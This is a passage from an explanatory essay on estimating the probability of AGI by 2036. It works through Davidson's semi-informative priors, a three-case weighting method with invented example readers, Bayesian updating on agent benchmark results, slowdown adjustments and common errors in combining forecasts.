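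Proponents of directed design could reasonably object that researchers before about 2000 had too little computing power to succeed, so their failures tell us little. The table therefore includes a row that starts in 2000.

### Davidson's lower starting point

A worse fault of Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Applied to AI, it implies that people in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of the rule but chose a lower initial chance. He looked at ambitious technologies that scientific fields had tried to build, among other comparisons, and settled on 1 in 300 for the first year, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the initial chance is 1/*M*, the chance in the year after *n* failures is 1/(*M* + *n*).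 An initial chance of 1 in 300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036.

Davidson also tried counting research and compute as trials. Using Laplace's original rule, with each year of one researcher's work as a trial, he got a 71% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. He rejected that unit because it allows no diminishing returns, and because someone using it would stay just as hopeful after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure. He preferred to count each 1% increase in total research, or in the compute of the largest training run, as a trial. He combined these with calendar years, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that the central estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

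These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much research and computing was being done and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately left out what AI systems can do. He also wrote that the method is less useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving. Today's measurements of progress, though imperfect, therefore deserve more weight than the base rate.

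Davidson's method needs only a rough belief about how much time or effort a goal like AGI takes, not literal trials, and it shows what follows from that belief. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* was therefore too harsh in calling the whole framework useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI would be. The method still shows that a history of failure can't by itself justify a probability much below 5%. To get that low, a person must also have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds of years.

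### Three cases and two readers

The base rate treats all the remaining work as one unknown. A better estimate separates the possibilities that people actually argue about. Sarma and colleagues describe the sufficiency of present methods as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into whether scaling will keep improving AI, and whether the improvements lead to general intelligence at all. That suggests three cases:

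- Present designs are enough, given more scale and ordinary refinements.
- AGI needs one or two new ideas, each about as important as the transformer.
- Something much harder is missing, such as a long series of breakthroughs.

A reader gives each case a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%, and then estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if that case is true. The reader multiplies each weight by its chance and adds the results to get an overall probability. Nora and Felix are imaginary readers whose numbers I invented to show the method.

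| Case | Nora's weight | Nora's chance by 2036 | Felix's weight | Felix's chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present designs are enough | 50% | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| One or two new ideas | 35% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Something much harder | 15% | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| **Total** | | **64%** | | **16%** |

Nora's total is 64% (45% + 17.5% + 1.5%), and Felix's is 16% (7% + 8% + 1%). Neither is certain of AGI by 2036 even if present designs are enough, because money, chips or electricity could run short. The chances they give in the middle case are both within the range suggested by how often major ideas have appeared since the 1980s.

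The chances in the last case are low because the probabilities of separate requirements are multiplied together. If AGI needs three independent breakthroughs and each has a 20% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all three is 0.8%. Davidson gives this example but warns that independence is a strong assumption. One breakthrough often helps with the next, so the true figure could be much higher.

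The table shows where Nora and Felix disagree. Nora would get 42% with her own weights and Felix's chances, and 34% with his weights and her chances. So a little over half of the 48-point gap between them comes from what they think AGI requires, and the rest comes from how fast they expect the work to go. Arguments about the need for world models or continual learning mostly affect the weights, while arguments about chip supply mostly affect the chances.

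### Revising the weights after a new finding

Davidson explains the principle with an imaginary button. A coin toss has secretly determined whether the button has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound each time you press it. You press it once and hear nothing. Silence is much more likely with the 1% button, so the probability that you have that one rises from 50% to 83%.

The same reasoning, known as Bayes' rule, applies to the three cases:

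new weight = old weight × chance of the finding in that case / overall chance of the finding

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed real tasks about 16 minutes long 80% of the time. Nora thinks the chance of that length exceeding an hour a year later is 70% if present designs are enough, 40% if one or two ideas are missing, and 20% if something much harder is missing.

| Case | Old weight | Chance of the finding | Weight × chance | New weight |
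|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present designs are enough | 50% | 70% | 35% | 67% |
| One or two new ideas | 35% | 40% | 14% | 27% |
| Something much harder | 15% | 20% | 3% | 6% |

The products add up to 52%, which is how likely Nora should have thought the finding was. Dividing each product by 52% gives the new weights, and her total rises from 64% to 75%. If Felix agrees about the chance of the finding in each case, his total rises from 16% to 25%. They still disagree, but both have moved a sensible distance in the same direction. (Strictly, both should also lower their ten-year chances slightly, because one of the ten years has gone.)

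If the tasks stay shorter than an hour, Nora's total falls to about 53% and Felix's to 11%. A person's present total must equal the average of the two possible later totals, weighted by how likely each result is. For Nora that is 0.52 × 75% + 0.48 × 53%, or 64%. A person who would raise an estimate after good results but not lower it after bad ones has made a mistake.

A finding changes the weights only if it is more likely in some cases than in others. Another record on a mathematics benchmark, even a remarkable one, may change them very little if people in all three camps expected it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the summary of an interview from July 2026, lists "trusting surface model impressiveness" as an error.

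### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

Nora and Felix both assumed that AI companies work at full speed. If each sees a 30% chance of a long slowdown that would halve the chance of AGI by 2036, they should multiply their totals by 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. Nora's 64% becomes 54%, and Felix's 16% becomes 14%.

A slowdown is probably more likely if the technology is advancing alarmingly fast, since governments and companies then have more reason to hold it back. If Nora puts the chance of a slowdown at 40% when present designs are enough, 20% when one or two ideas are missing and 5% in the hardest case, her average is 28%. Her total is then 53%, compared with 55% if the 28% applied equally to every case. The type of restraint matters more than this correction. Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible, but either could leave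 companies free to build a system that only matches people at most cognitive work.

### Mistakes in combining evidence

People often count forecasts that rely on the same source as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between early and late AGI, and six forecasts each double the odds of early AGI. If the forecasts are independent, the odds become 64 to 1, or 98%. If all six depend on the same report from METR, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the odds are about 2 to 1, or 67%.

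Another mistake is to treat a narrow milestone as AGI. Forecasting sites need questions whose answers someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this tends to make their targets easier and their dates earlier. A reader can correct for this by estimating the chance of AGI both if the milestone is reached and if it isn't. For example, she might give an 80% chance that AI replaces programmers by 2030. If that happens, she gives AGI a 70% chance by 2036, and otherwise 15%. Her probability of AGI by 2036 is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 15%, or 59%, well below the 80% she gave the milestone.

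Readers also tend to forget that their whole model may be wrong, because the three cases leave out something important or the invented chances are far off. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to spread probability over a wide range of dates, and he suggests mixing the forecasts of experts who disagree. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. His argument is sound, but some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, so a simple mixture overstates the uncertainty.

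To allow for this, a reader can keep most of the weight on the model and give the rest to an outside estimate. A straight line between Ord's figures gives about 45% by the end of 2036. If Nora and Felix, after discounting for a slowdown, give that figure a quarter of the weight, Nora's estimate goes from 54% to 52% and Felix's from 14% to 21%. The adjustment matters most for people who are nearly certain. With only a 10% weight on the outside estimate, a result of 1% becomes about 5%, and 99% becomes about 94%.
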